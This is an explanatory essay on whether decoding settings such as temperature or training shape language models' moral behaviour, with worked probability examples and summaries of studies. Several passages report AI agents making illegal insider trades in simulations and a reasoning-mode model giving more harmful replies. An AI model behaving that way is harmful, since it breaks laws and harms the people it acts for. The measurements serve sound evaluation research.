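# Do Decoding Settings or Training Matter More for the Ethical Behaviour of Language Models?

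## Decoding settings, training and ethical behaviour: the basic concepts

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time by estimating which piece is likely to come next. During training, its developers shape those estimates by adjusting the billions of internal numbers, called weights, that the program uses to calculate them. Whoever later runs the model chooses the decoding settings, which control how the program uses the estimates to pick each piece. The most familiar setting is temperature, a number that makes the choice more or less random.

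When a model gives moral advice or acts for someone through software tools, its behaviour may depend on both its decoding settings and its training. Researchers disagree about how much each matters. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, tested 14 models in the role of a teacher and concluded that temperature matters little compared with more basic factors, such as whether a model reasons before it answers. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, found that changing the temperature alone could shift one model's rate of simulated insider trading by 48 percentage points, while other models did not commit the offence at any temperature.

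### From token scores to text

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, known as a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the notation of *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), slightly simplified, the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

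where $z_i$ is the token's score and $T$ is the temperature. The software divides every score by $T$, raises $e$ to the power of each result, and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. It then picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text as input. An early token can therefore steer everything after it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, write the probability of a whole reply as the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on all the tokens before it.

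Suppose a user asks whether to report a colleague's mistake, and only four tokens could open the reply: "Yes", "No", "Perhaps" and "Only", with scores of 2.30, 1.79, 1.10 and 0. At $T = 1$ the exponentials come to roughly 10, 6, 3 and 1. They add up to 20, so the probabilities are 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent. Other settings turn the same four scores into different odds (percentages, rounded):

| Setting | Yes | No | Perhaps | Only |
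|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, nothing discarded | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| T = 0.5 | 68.5 | 24.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| T = 2 | 37.9 | 29.4 | 20.8 | 12.0 |
| Greedy decoding (T = 0) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k with k = 2, T = 1 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p with p = 0.9, T = 1 | 52.6 | 31.6 | 15.8 | 0 |

Halving the temperature squares the exponentials, to 100, 36, 9 and 1, which makes the most likely token even more likely. Doubling it takes the square roots of the original exponentials, which brings the probabilities closer together.

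Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token. The formula is undefined at $T = 0$ because it divides by $T$, but as $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top token, so greedy decoding is usually called "temperature 0". *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats greedy decoding and temperature sampling as solutions to the same problem, which is to maximise the expected score plus a bonus for spreading out the probability. Temperature sets the size of the bonus, which is zero for greedy decoding.

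In theory, a model at $T = 0$ gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, but Libert and colleagues still found differences between batches of runs at that setting. A company that hosts a model may also ignore, rescale or refuse the temperature a user requests, so it is safer to call the requested value the nominal temperature.

Top-k and top-p are forms of truncation, which discards unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked tokens. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities together reach the threshold p. In the example, "Yes", "No" and "Perhaps" together reach 95 per cent, so a threshold of 0.9 removes only the last token. With either method, the software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100 per cent.

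Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* because always seeking the most probable words made text more predictable than human writing, while sampling from the full distribution made it too improbable to be coherent. Wang and colleagues explain that a fixed k also causes problems, since it excludes reasonable candidates when the model's probabilities are spread widely and admits bad ones when they are concentrated. Top-p adapts to the shape of the distribution, so it also responds to temperature. If the software applies temperature first, a threshold of 0.9 keeps two of the four tokens at $T = 0.5$, three at $T = 1$ and all four at $T = 2$. A study that reports its temperature but not its top-p therefore does not fully describe how it sampled tokens.

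### What training changes

None of these settings touches the weights. Training does, and so it changes the scores themselves.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and whatever that text contains about promises, theft or loyalty affects the scores the model assigns to possible next tokens. Because predicting text well is a different aim from behaving well, developers add further stages, collectively called post-training, to improve the model's behaviour.

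One kind of post-training is fine-tuning on examples. Developers assemble prompts paired with good answers, usually far fewer than the pretraining texts, and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. If such training raised the score of "No" in the example from 1.79 to 2.71 and left the other three scores unchanged, the exponential of that score would rise from 6 to 15. At $T = 1$, the probability of "No" would rise from 30 to about 52 per cent, making it the most likely opening.

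Reinforcement learning trains a model without example answers. The model writes several replies, some procedure assigns each a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded replies more likely. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, applied this to moral argument. They had a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, argue 156 dilemmas from classic novels under each of five ethical theories, which made 780 prompts. The model wrote eight arguments for every prompt. The same model then compared all 28 pairs for argument quality, in both orders, and those 56 comparisons determined the rewards. The procedure did not check whether the arguments reached the right verdict.

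Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. Comparing the checkpoints from before and after a training stage is the most direct way to see what that stage did. Comparing two companies' models gives much weaker evidence about training, because the models will differ in pretraining text, size and post-training.

### Where reasoning mode belongs

Many recent models can write out intermediate thinking before they answer. This reasoning mode is hard to classify as either a setting or a result of training. Models learn to reason at length through training, often reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but in many models the user can turn the mode on or off for each request, much like setting the temperature. Jiang and colleagues ran one model, Qwen3-235B, with reasoning on and off, and *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*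 (2026) compares "instant" and "thinking" modes across five model families.

Whether reasoning mode counts as a setting or as training can decide the answer to the main question, because any large effect of switching it on will be credited to the chosen category. Neither category quite fits. Switching the mode on and off in one model shows what reasoning does at the moment of use, given that the model has already learned to reason. It cannot show how learning to reason changed the model's behaviour with the mode off, which requires comparing checkpoints from before and after the reasoning training. It seems best to treat reasoning mode as a separate factor and to record, for each study, whether the researchers switched the mode or trained the model to reason.

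Reasoning also gives temperature more chances to affect a model's verdict. A model that answers immediately may settle its verdict in one or two tokens, whereas a model that reasons first samples hundreds or thousands of tokens before answering, any of which may change the direction of its argument.

### What researchers measure as ethical behaviour

The phrase "ethical behaviour" covers several different measurements. Some researchers grade the average quality of a model's moral answers. Jiang and colleagues, for example, had nine experts assign each reply to one of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's three levels of moral development, then averaged the results into a score between 1 and 3. Replies that appeal to general principles score higher on this scale, but they may not reflect better decisions. Other tests measure accuracy on questions with an agreed answer, such as picking the moral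 of a fable.

A different approach is to count harmful or unlawful actions. The researcher repeatedly runs a model through a situation where it can do something wrong and reports the share of runs in which it does so, called the violation rate. This rate can change independently of answer quality. In the teacher study, turning on Qwen3-235B's reasoning mode raised both its moral development score and its rate of harmful replies.

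The remaining measurement is consistency, which is whether a model gives the same verdict, that is, chooses the same option, when nothing morally relevant has changed. Measuring it requires no view about which answer is right. One can test consistency by repeating the identical prompt or by rewording it while keeping its meaning, and a model can be consistent in one test but not in the other. For example, a model that answers "Yes" a hundred times out of a hundred to one wording of a dilemma and "No" a hundred times out of a hundred to another is perfectly consistent across repeated runs but completely inconsistent across the two paraphrases.

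Something close to this happens in practice. Libert and colleagues ran five wordings of each scenario 100 times apiece at a temperature of 0.7. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, at one level of stakes in one scenario, the rate of the measured action differed by 99 percentage points between wordings. One wording must therefore have produced the action almost never and another almost always, so each was nearly deterministic by itself. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* the same model looks very steady: its verdict stayed the same after rewording in ten out of ten pairs in instant mode and in nine out of ten when thinking. Ten pairs are few, and giving a binary verdict on a scenario is a different task from making a decision inside a simulated job. Still, either result alone would give the wrong idea of how this model handles paraphrase.

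The two kinds of agreement are partly related. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured how consistently four models judged the same scenario when asked repeatedly, and how often changing its presentation flipped the verdict. Verdicts flipped more often in scenarios that the models judged less consistently, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.49 depending on the model. Squaring these correlations shows that inconsistency across repeated judgements accounts for about 5 to 24 per cent of the variation in flips.

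Temperature affects a model's consistency much more clearly when a question is repeated word for word than when it is paraphrased. Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *SaGE*, put 500 moral questions to language models at several temperatures, asking each question five times in the same words and then in five paraphrases. As temperature rose, answers to the identical prompts agreed less, while agreement across the paraphrases hardly changed. They concluded that moral consistency is an intrinsic property of a model and does not depend on temperature. Their results support that only for paraphrases, and the models they used are now old.

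Training can also improve one measure while worsening another. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues kept temperature at 0.7 and top-p at 0.95 in all their evaluations, so decoding cannot explain what changed. After training, the share of ambiguous dilemmas in which the model switched its verdict when the options appeared in reverse order fell from 14.3 to 6.6 per cent, but accuracy on the fables also fell, from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent. Training, as well as temperature, can affect agreement between repeated runs. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), the values expressed in ten long answers, all drawn at a temperature of 0.9, agreed more closely after alignment training, the post-training meant to bring a model into line with human preferences.

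### What "more influence" means

Whether temperature or training matters more therefore depends on which outcome is measured and how far each factor is varied. In the four-token example, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 lifts the probability of "No" from 0 to about 25 per cent. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only five percentage points, and raising it from 1 to 2 lowers the probability by less than one point. Someone who tested only the range from 0 to 0.5 would conclude that temperature has a large effect, while someone who tested only 1 to 2 would conclude that it has almost none, even with the same model and prompt.

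The imagined fine-tuning that raised the score of "No" adds about 22 percentage points to the probability of "No" at $T = 1$ and about 10 at $T = 2$. Under greedy decoding it adds 100, because "No" now scores higher than "Yes" and greedy decoding always picks the highest-scoring answer. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Where interactions are strong, no single ranking of the factors holds at every setting.

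The apparent size of temperature's effect also depends on the scale used to measure robustness. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models fill in a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different characters. They defined moral robustness as 1 divided by the average spread of a model's ratings when it repeats a question in the same role. As temperature approaches zero, the spread vanishes and robustness grows without limit, so one can make the effect of temperature as large as one likes by starting the range low enough. The study itself kept temperature at 0.1 throughout, so it could not measure how much of the variation in robustness temperature causes. Under that setting, the company family a model came from accounted for 96 per cent of the variation (measured on a logarithmic scale). Costa and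 colleagues take this as evidence that post-training mainly determines robustness, but a company's models have more in common than their post-training.

The size of the training change also needs to be specified, because "training" can refer to a few hundred extra examples, the whole of post-training, or a switch to another company's model, and these differ greatly in size. A well-formed version of the question would be whether, for a given outcome and set of prompts, moving the temperature from 0 to 1 changes the result more than replacing the checkpoint from before safety training with the one from after it. The two groups that reached opposite conclusions both used temperatures from 0 to 1, but they measured different things. Jiang and colleagues scored personality, moral reasoning and harmful replies in simulated teachers, while Libert and colleagues counted illegal trades.

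## What temperature can and cannot change in theory

### When one token settles the verdict

Some of the question can be answered with arithmetic alone. Suppose a model must reply "Yes" or "No" to a request, its first token settles the matter, and "Yes" is the violation. Dividing the softmax probability of one token by that of the other cancels the total they share. Taking natural logarithms then leaves

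$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}}{T}$$

where $p$ is the violation rate. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a violation. It is zero when the two answers are equally likely, negative when "No" is likelier and positive when "Yes" is. At $T = 1$ the log-odds equal the gap between the two scores, so at any other temperature they equal the $T = 1$ value divided by $T$.

A model that violates 5 per cent of the time at $T = 1$ has log-odds of $\ln(0.05/0.95)$, or about −2.94. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds to −5.89, a violation rate of 0.28 per cent. Doubling the temperature from $T = 1$ instead halves the log-odds to −1.47, a rate of 19 per cent. As the temperature rises further, the log-odds approach zero but never exceed it, so the rate never passes 50 per cent.

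Training has no such upper limit. If fine-tuning adds 4 to the log-odds of a violation, they rise from −2.94 to 1.06 and the violation rate at $T = 1$ becomes 74 per cent.

| Temperature | Violation rate before training (%) | Violation rate after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 89 |
| 1 | 5 | 74 |
| 2 | 19 | 63 |

Unlike training, temperature therefore cannot reverse a one-token preference. The table also shows that a low temperature is not safe in itself. It makes the original model violate less often and the retrained model more often, because it strengthens each model's existing preference.

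The softmax formula works well when the answer is a single token. Costa and colleagues used it to calculate how the five OpenAI models in their moral questionnaire study would respond at temperatures other than 0.1. Their prompts told each model to begin with a rating from 0 to 5, so they could read off the probabilities of the six digits and apply the formula. To check the calculation, they took the smallest model in each series and drew 50 answers to every question at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. The sampled results agreed well with the predicted curves. The predictions were slightly too spread out because OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens, and the researchers had to guess the probability of any missing digit. Moral robustness fell as temperature rose, but the five models kept the same order throughout the range studied.

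### Why long answers are different

An agent writes a lot of text before it decides whether to make an illegal trade, and temperature affects the sampling of every token. The one-token rule fails in this case, as a small example shows.

Suppose a model can begin an answer with a careful line of thought, which has probability 0.4, or with either of two lax ones, which have probability 0.3 each. It then commits a violation 1 per cent of the time after the careful opening and 95 per cent of the time after either lax one. At $T = 1$ the overall violation rate is $0.4 \times 0.01 + 0.6 \times 0.95$, or 57 per cent. Under greedy decoding the rate is zero, because the model always picks the careful opening and then the more likely continuation, which contains no violation. The careful opening is the most likely single option, although the two lax ones are more likely combined.

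At $T = 0.5$ the software squares the three opening probabilities and rescales them, so that the lax openings together get 53 per cent instead of 60. It also sharpens the later choice, pushing the 95 per cent up to 99.7 and the 1 per cent down to 0.01. The same calculation at other temperatures gives:

| Temperature, applied at every step | Chance of a lax opening (%) | Violation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
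| 0 (greedy) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 53 | 53 |
| 1 | 60 | 57 |
| 2 | 63 | 55 |

Unlike in the one-token case, raising the temperature here turns a model that never violates into one that usually does, and most of the change happens below $T = 0.5$. Above $T = 1$ the rate falls slightly, because the later choice within each lax path moves closer to even odds. If the labels are swapped, so that two careful paths compete with one lax path, greedy decoding violates every time, while sampling at $T = 1$ violates only 39 per cent of the time.

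Temperature preserves the ranking of individual tokens, but it can change the ranking of verdicts when one verdict's probability is split among many tokens or paths. This can happen even when the answer is a single token. If "No" has a probability of 0.4 while "Yes" and "Sure" have 0.3 each, the affirmative verdict is more likely overall, but a low enough temperature makes "No" more likely.

An insider-trading test by Libert and colleagues offers evidence on whether real agents behave more like the one-token case or the branching one. Qwen3 235B broke the rules in 1.7 per cent of runs at $T = 0$ and in about 30 per cent from $T = 0.7$ upward. More than half of the increase occurred by $T = 0.3$, so the rate there was 16 per cent or more. Fitting the one-token formula to 30 per cent at $T = 0.7$ gives log-odds of −0.85 at that temperature and −0.59 at $T = 1$. The formula then predicts 12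 per cent at $T = 0.3$, which is too low, and 36 per cent at $T = 1$, which is too high.

Neither miss is large. Each reported rate comes from 300 runs, and when Libert and colleagues repeated whole batches at a fixed temperature, the rate varied by 3 to 10 percentage points. Qwen's figures are evidence against the formula mainly because the measured curve rises faster than the predicted one and then flattens out.

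DeepSeek V3.1's results are harder to reconcile with a one-token choice. Its violation rate rose from 5.3 per cent at $T = 0$ to 53.3 per cent at $T = 0.6$ and then declined. Under the formula, a rate above one half at $T = 0.6$ would mean that the violation had the higher score, so greedy decoding should have produced it every time. Given sampling error, the true rate could be just under one half, but then it should have kept rising slightly at higher temperatures. A branching process can produce both the steep rise and the later decline, but proving that branching caused them would require examining the text the model wrote before it decided.

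### One formula for training and temperature

Temperature and training look like quite different interventions, but a standard result in reinforcement learning puts them in the same formula. When developers train a model to earn a reward, they often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. Write $\pi_0(y)$ for the original model's probability of a complete answer $y$, and $r(y)$ for the reward that answer earns. Training then looks for the new probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

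$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over answers drawn from the new model. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

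*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero, while requiring the probabilities to add up to 1, gives $\ln \pi(y) = \ln \pi_0(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant. Therefore

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The new model is the old one with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on that answer's reward. For any two answers, the logarithm of their probability ratio shifts by their difference in reward divided by $\beta$. The fine-tuning that added 4 to the log-odds in the one-token example corresponds to a reward advantage of $4\beta$, which is 0.4 if $\beta$ is 0.1.

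Because this reward applies to complete answers, its effect does not depend on how many paths lead to a violation. If the reward is reduced by $4\beta$ for every violating answer, the log-odds of a violation fall by exactly 4. In the branching example, this lowers the violation rate at $T = 1$ from 57 to 2.4 per cent. Temperature alone would get the rate that low only at about $T = 0.065$. However, the formula describes an ideal. Real training stops short of the optimum, and because a model uses the same weights for every prompt, developers cannot adjust the probability of each answer separately.

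Temperature enters the formula when the reward is the model's own opinion of its answers. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, set the reward equal to $\ln \pi_0(y)$, the logarithm of the probability that the original model gave the answer. The formula becomes

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 1 + \frac{1}{\beta}$$

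Raising probabilities to the power $\alpha$ and rescaling them is what a temperature of $1/\alpha$ does, except that here it acts on whole answers. With $\beta = 1$, for example, training on this reward has the same effect as halving the whole-answer temperature. Lowering that temperature is therefore equivalent to training the model to prefer whatever it already found likely, without any outside information about right and wrong.

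Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, write both influences together:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\alpha}\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

When we compare two answers again, we multiply the log of their probability ratio under the old model by $\alpha$, then add their reward difference divided by $\beta$. Because $\alpha$ is positive, the multiplication can strengthen or weaken a preference, but only the added reward term can reverse it. The one-token result was a small example of this.

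Mittal and colleagues used the framework to test how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from sharpening alone, which means concentrating probability on answers the model already favours. They trained three small models on mathematics. On easier problems, methods that sharpen at sampling time were sometimes competitive with training on correct answers. On harder competition problems, they did worse than ordinary sampling, while reward training consistently improved results. Training a model to sharpen itself was unstable. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on one test was 63.5 per cent when the researchers stopped training early and 19.6 per cent when training ran to the end, because the most probable answers tend to be short.

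The size of these effects may not carry over from mathematics to ethics, which often lacks checkable answers, but the condition for sharpening to help should. Tomihari and Sato show that the gain depends on the covariance between the true reward and the model's own log-probability. For moral behaviour, this means that a lower whole-answer temperature helps only to the extent that the model gives higher probability to better answers.

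### Whole answers and single tokens

The temperature that users can set applies to each token separately, which is not equivalent to applying a temperature to the whole answer. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call the belief that they are equivalent "a common misconception". The two kinds of temperature can even move a violation rate in opposite directions.

Suppose a model opens its reply with "No" 45 per cent of the time and always continues to the same refusal. The other 55 per cent of the time it opens with "Sure" and splits evenly between two harmful plans, each with a probability of 0.275. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole answers squares the probabilities 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275 and rescales them, which lowers the violation rate from 55 to 43 per cent. Applying the same temperature token by token squares and rescales 0.45 and 0.55 at the first step, which raises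 the violation rate to 60 per cent. As the temperature approaches zero, the violation rate falls to zero in the whole-answer case, because the refusal is the most likely complete answer. In the token-by-token case, which becomes greedy decoding, it rises to 100 per cent because "Sure" is the most likely first token.

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces the difference to the rescaling. Token-by-token sampling divides by a new total at each step, which depends on the text so far, while whole-answer sampling divides once, by the same total for every answer. Tomihari and Sato give the exact size of the gap in terms of Rényi entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread over a token's possible continuations. In the example, "No" has one continuation (entropy 0) and "Sure" has two equally likely ones (entropy $\ln 2$). At a temperature of 0.5,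 the odds of opening with "No" are therefore twice as high under whole-answer sampling as under token-by-token sampling. More generally, when two tokens are about equally likely, a low whole-answer temperature favours the one that leads to fewer, more probable endings.

Nobody can calculate whole-answer probabilities exactly for realistic lengths, because that would require summing over every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate the result by drafting some text, regenerating it from a random point, and accepting or rejecting the new version according to how probable each version is. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that such samplers do not reproduce the intended distribution accurately with a realistic amount of computing. Tomihari and Sato avoid the extra computing at the time of use by training a model to imitate the sharpened distribution,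 which puts the effect of the sampling method into the model's weights. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) does something similar.

### Sampling guided by a reward

Temperature, top-p and top-k use only the model's own probabilities. Other sampling methods add an outside judgement without changing the model's weights. In the simplest, best-of-n, the model writes $n$ complete answers, a second model scores them, and the user sees only the top-scoring one.

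If the scorer always ranks acceptable answers above violations, best-of-n violates only when every draft does, which happens with probability $p^n$. For the branching model at $T = 1$, 16 drafts would cut the violation rate from 57 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. For a model that violates in 95 per cent of drafts, 16 drafts would only cut it to 44 per cent. If the scorer instead always preferred the illegal trade because of its profit, a model that violates in 5 per cent of drafts would make that trade in 56 per cent of cases with 16 drafts. Unlike temperature in the one-token case, best-of-n can turn a minority behaviour into the majority one.

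Researchers often describe the strength of best-of-n by how far it moves the output from the original model. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the KL divergence is at most

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$ this comes to 1.84 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. The expression is an upper limit, although earlier work treated it as exact, and the true divergence can be far smaller. Suppose a model has only two possible answers and gives the violating one 5 per cent of the time, and a perfect scorer chooses among its samples. Best-of-16 then almost always returns the acceptable answer, but the divergence is only about 0.05 nats because removing a rare answer hardly changes the distribution.

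A reward can also guide the choice of each token as the model writes. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rule, which adds a weighted reward for the partial answer to the log-probability of each candidate token. This rule only approximates the ideal formula in the previous section, because finding the correct probability for the next token would require adding up the rewards of all the answers that could follow it.

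*Q♯* (2025) gives an example of how such guidance can go wrong. One branch leads to a reward of 0.1. The other contains a path with a reward of 1, but the original model takes that path only 5 per cent of the time and otherwise gets no reward. If the guide scores each branch by how the original model would continue, the second branch scores only 0.05, so the guide chooses the first. A model trained on the same reward would learn to enter the second branch and take the good path.

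Chittepu and colleagues compared guided decoding with fine-tuning on helpfulness and harmlessness. They scored each answer by taking one model's helpfulness rating and subtracting another model's harm rating multiplied by a weight. They used a small set of prompts to choose a weight that would keep average harm within a set limit. With this combined score, best-of-n gave the best results of the methods that did not retrain the model, and it came close to the fine-tuned models without matching them. *DeAL* (2024), an older comparison in which human annotators rated answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, reports the best outcome when reinforcement learning and guided decoding were used together.

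Guided decoding relies on training in a different network, because the scoring models learned what people consider harmful from labelled examples. These results therefore should not count in favour of decoding settings. Developers can also train a model with the later selection step in mind. *InfAlign* (2024) adjusts the reward to suit the sampling procedure, and reports win rates 3 to 8 per cent better than those of standard training methods under that procedure.

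### How post-training narrows the options

Temperature can only redistribute probability among the options to which a model already gives substantial probability, and post-training usually leaves fewer of those. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures this with the branching factor, the effective number of next tokens the model is choosing among. It is calculated by averaging the model's uncertainty (its entropy) per token over an answer and raising $e$ to that power. A branching factor of 1 means there is no choice, and a factor of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were picking evenly among ten tokens.

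They compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with aligned versions of the same models. Post-training reduced the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and sometimes from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. For the Llama models, post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or prompt complexity did.

Models differed in which stage of post-training lowered the branching factor most. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, fine-tuning on examples lowered it by 42.3 per cent and training on preferences by 20.5 per cent. In the 13-billion-parameter version, fine-tuning lowered it by 14.9 per cent and preference training by 25.6 per cent.

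If few options remain, changing the temperature should make less difference. Yang and colleagues tested this on science and mathematics questions, comparing accuracy at their default settings ($T = 0.6$, top-p 0.9) with accuracy at $T = 1$ and nothing discarded:

| Model | Post-training | Default accuracy (%) | Accuracy at T = 1, nothing discarded (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | No | 78.0 | 63.5 | 18.6 |
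| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Yes | 78.5 | 75.9 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 54.0 | 37.0 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yes | 63.0 | 50.5 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes, for long reasoning | 66.3 | 59.7 | 10.0 |

At each size, the models with post-training lost less. Yang and colleagues put the loss for aligned models at under 10 per cent, but the smaller Instruct model lost almost 20 per cent, more than the large base model. Post-training seems to weaken the effect of decoding settings without removing it, at least in small models. The test also left out temperatures below 0.6, where the trading agents' violation rates changed fastest.

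Later work examines where in an answer the narrowing happens. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) finds that first-token probabilities become steadily more concentrated during reinforcement learning. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) reports that uncertainty collapses first at the tokens where an answer could branch. In the branching example, temperature had its effect at those tokens, so this kind of training should reduce temperature's effect on verdicts as well as on wording.

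A high temperature may not fully undo the narrowing. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked models to pick a random digit from 0 to 9 and examined the probabilities of the first token. The base version of Qwen3-8B gave every digit between 5 and 14 per cent, while the post-trained version gave 66 per cent to one digit and 31 per cent to another. By the softmax formula, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would still leave those two digits with about 82 per cent between them. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 10 and many values of top-p and top-k, but none produced an even spread. At extreme temperatures, the models often failed to answer in the required format.

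The same arithmetic applies to a refusal as to the choice of a digit. If post-training has reduced the chance of a violation to 0.01 per cent at $T = 1$, and a single token determines whether the model refuses, then doubling the temperature raises that chance only to about 1 per cent. At any temperature between 0 and 1, an experiment with 300 runs would most likely record no violations. A model could therefore appear insensitive to temperature because its violation rate was too low to detect throughout that range.

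Post-training can concentrate probability on a bad answer as firmly as on a good one, so concentration does not make a model well behaved. A low branching factor also does not prove that a verdict is stable. If 99 tokens of a 100-token answer are certain and the remaining one is an even choice between reporting a fraud and hiding it, the branching factor is $e^{(\ln 2)/100}$, or about 1.007. That is almost the minimum of 1, even though the two verdicts are equally likely.

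New information can also widen the model's options again. Yang and colleagues gave models a task and a partial plan, then told them that part of the plan had failed. The branching factor was higher than after a message that everything was going as expected, although the increase was smaller in heavily aligned models. An agent usually receives many such messages during a job, so temperature may matter more for agents than single-question tests suggest.

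### Small rates and repeated use

A violation rate describes one run, but people use the same model many times. If each run has the same probability $p$ of a violation and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one violation in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

DeepSeek V3.1's lowest reported violation rate in the trading runs was 5.3 per cent, at $T = 0$. At that rate, the chance of at least one violation in 20 runs is 66 per cent. At the peak rate of 53.3 per cent, the chance is 78 per cent in just two runs.

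How much a lower violation rate helps depends on how many times the model is run. In the one-token example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut the violation rate from 5 to 0.28 per cent. Over 20 runs, the chance of at least one violation falls from 64 to about 5 per cent. Over 1,000 runs, it falls only from near certainty to 94 per cent. Keeping that chance below 5 per cent over 1,000 runs requires a violation rate of about 0.005 per cent per run, which a test with a few hundred runs cannot confirm.

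The formula overstates the chance of seeing a violation across repeated runs of one prompt when the risk is spread unevenly across prompts. Suppose a model always violates on 5.3 per cent of prompts and never on the rest. Running one randomly chosen prompt 20 times then gives a 5.3 per cent chance of seeing any violation, the same as running it once. Running 20 different randomly chosen prompts gives a 66 per cent chance, which matches the formula. Greedy decoding tends to concentrate the risk in certain prompts because each prompt gets nearly the same answer every time, while sampling at a higher temperature spreads the risk across repeated runs of the same prompt. Two settings with the same average violation rate can therefore carry quite different risks for a user, depending on whether they repeat one question or ask many.

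## The 14-model teacher study that found temperature mattered little

In theory, the effect of temperature depends on how firmly a model already favours one answer, so experiments are needed to show how much it matters in practice. Jiang and colleagues ran one of the broadest, using three kinds of test on 14 models at five temperatures. They presented it in November 2025 at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, and named their test suite "Educator-role Moral and Normative Large Language Models Profiling", also shortened to EMNLP. In their abstract, they report that temperature and other settings have "limited influence except in some risk behaviors".

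The published scores support the claim that temperature had little effect on the averages the study measured. They provide much less evidence about training, which the researchers never varied. One of the statistical tests also overstates the evidence on reasoning.

### Three tests for simulated teachers

The researchers began each test by asking the model to play a teacher and stay in that role. In the personality test, the model rated how well short statements described it, on a scale from 0 to 6. Sixty statements came from HEXACO-60, a general questionnaire covering six traits such as honesty-humility and emotionality. Another 78 came from an expanded version of a scale made for teachers, which covers 13 traits such as fairness and empathy. The original scale had 39 statements, and the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write 39 more. They put each statement to the model ten times and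 kept the most common rating. The models described an idealised person who was more honest and humble and less emotional than the 100 working teachers they were compared with.

The moral reasoning test used 88 dilemmas. In 29, care for a student conflicts with formal rules. The others concern fairness and school standards (13), confidentiality (12), loyalty to colleagues (18) and parents' wishes (16). Experts in education and ethics wrote the first examples, GPT-4o produced variations, and the experts then screened the results. Each model gave a free-form answer explaining what it would do and why.

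Nine raters, who each had or were working towards a doctorate in a relevant field, then voted on which of Kohlberg's three levels each reply showed. Level 1 covers self-interest and fear of punishment, level 2 covers social approval and respect for rules, and level 3 covers fairness and general principles. The moral stage score is the average level of a model's replies, so a model with a quarter of its replies at level 2 and the rest at level 3 scores 2.75.

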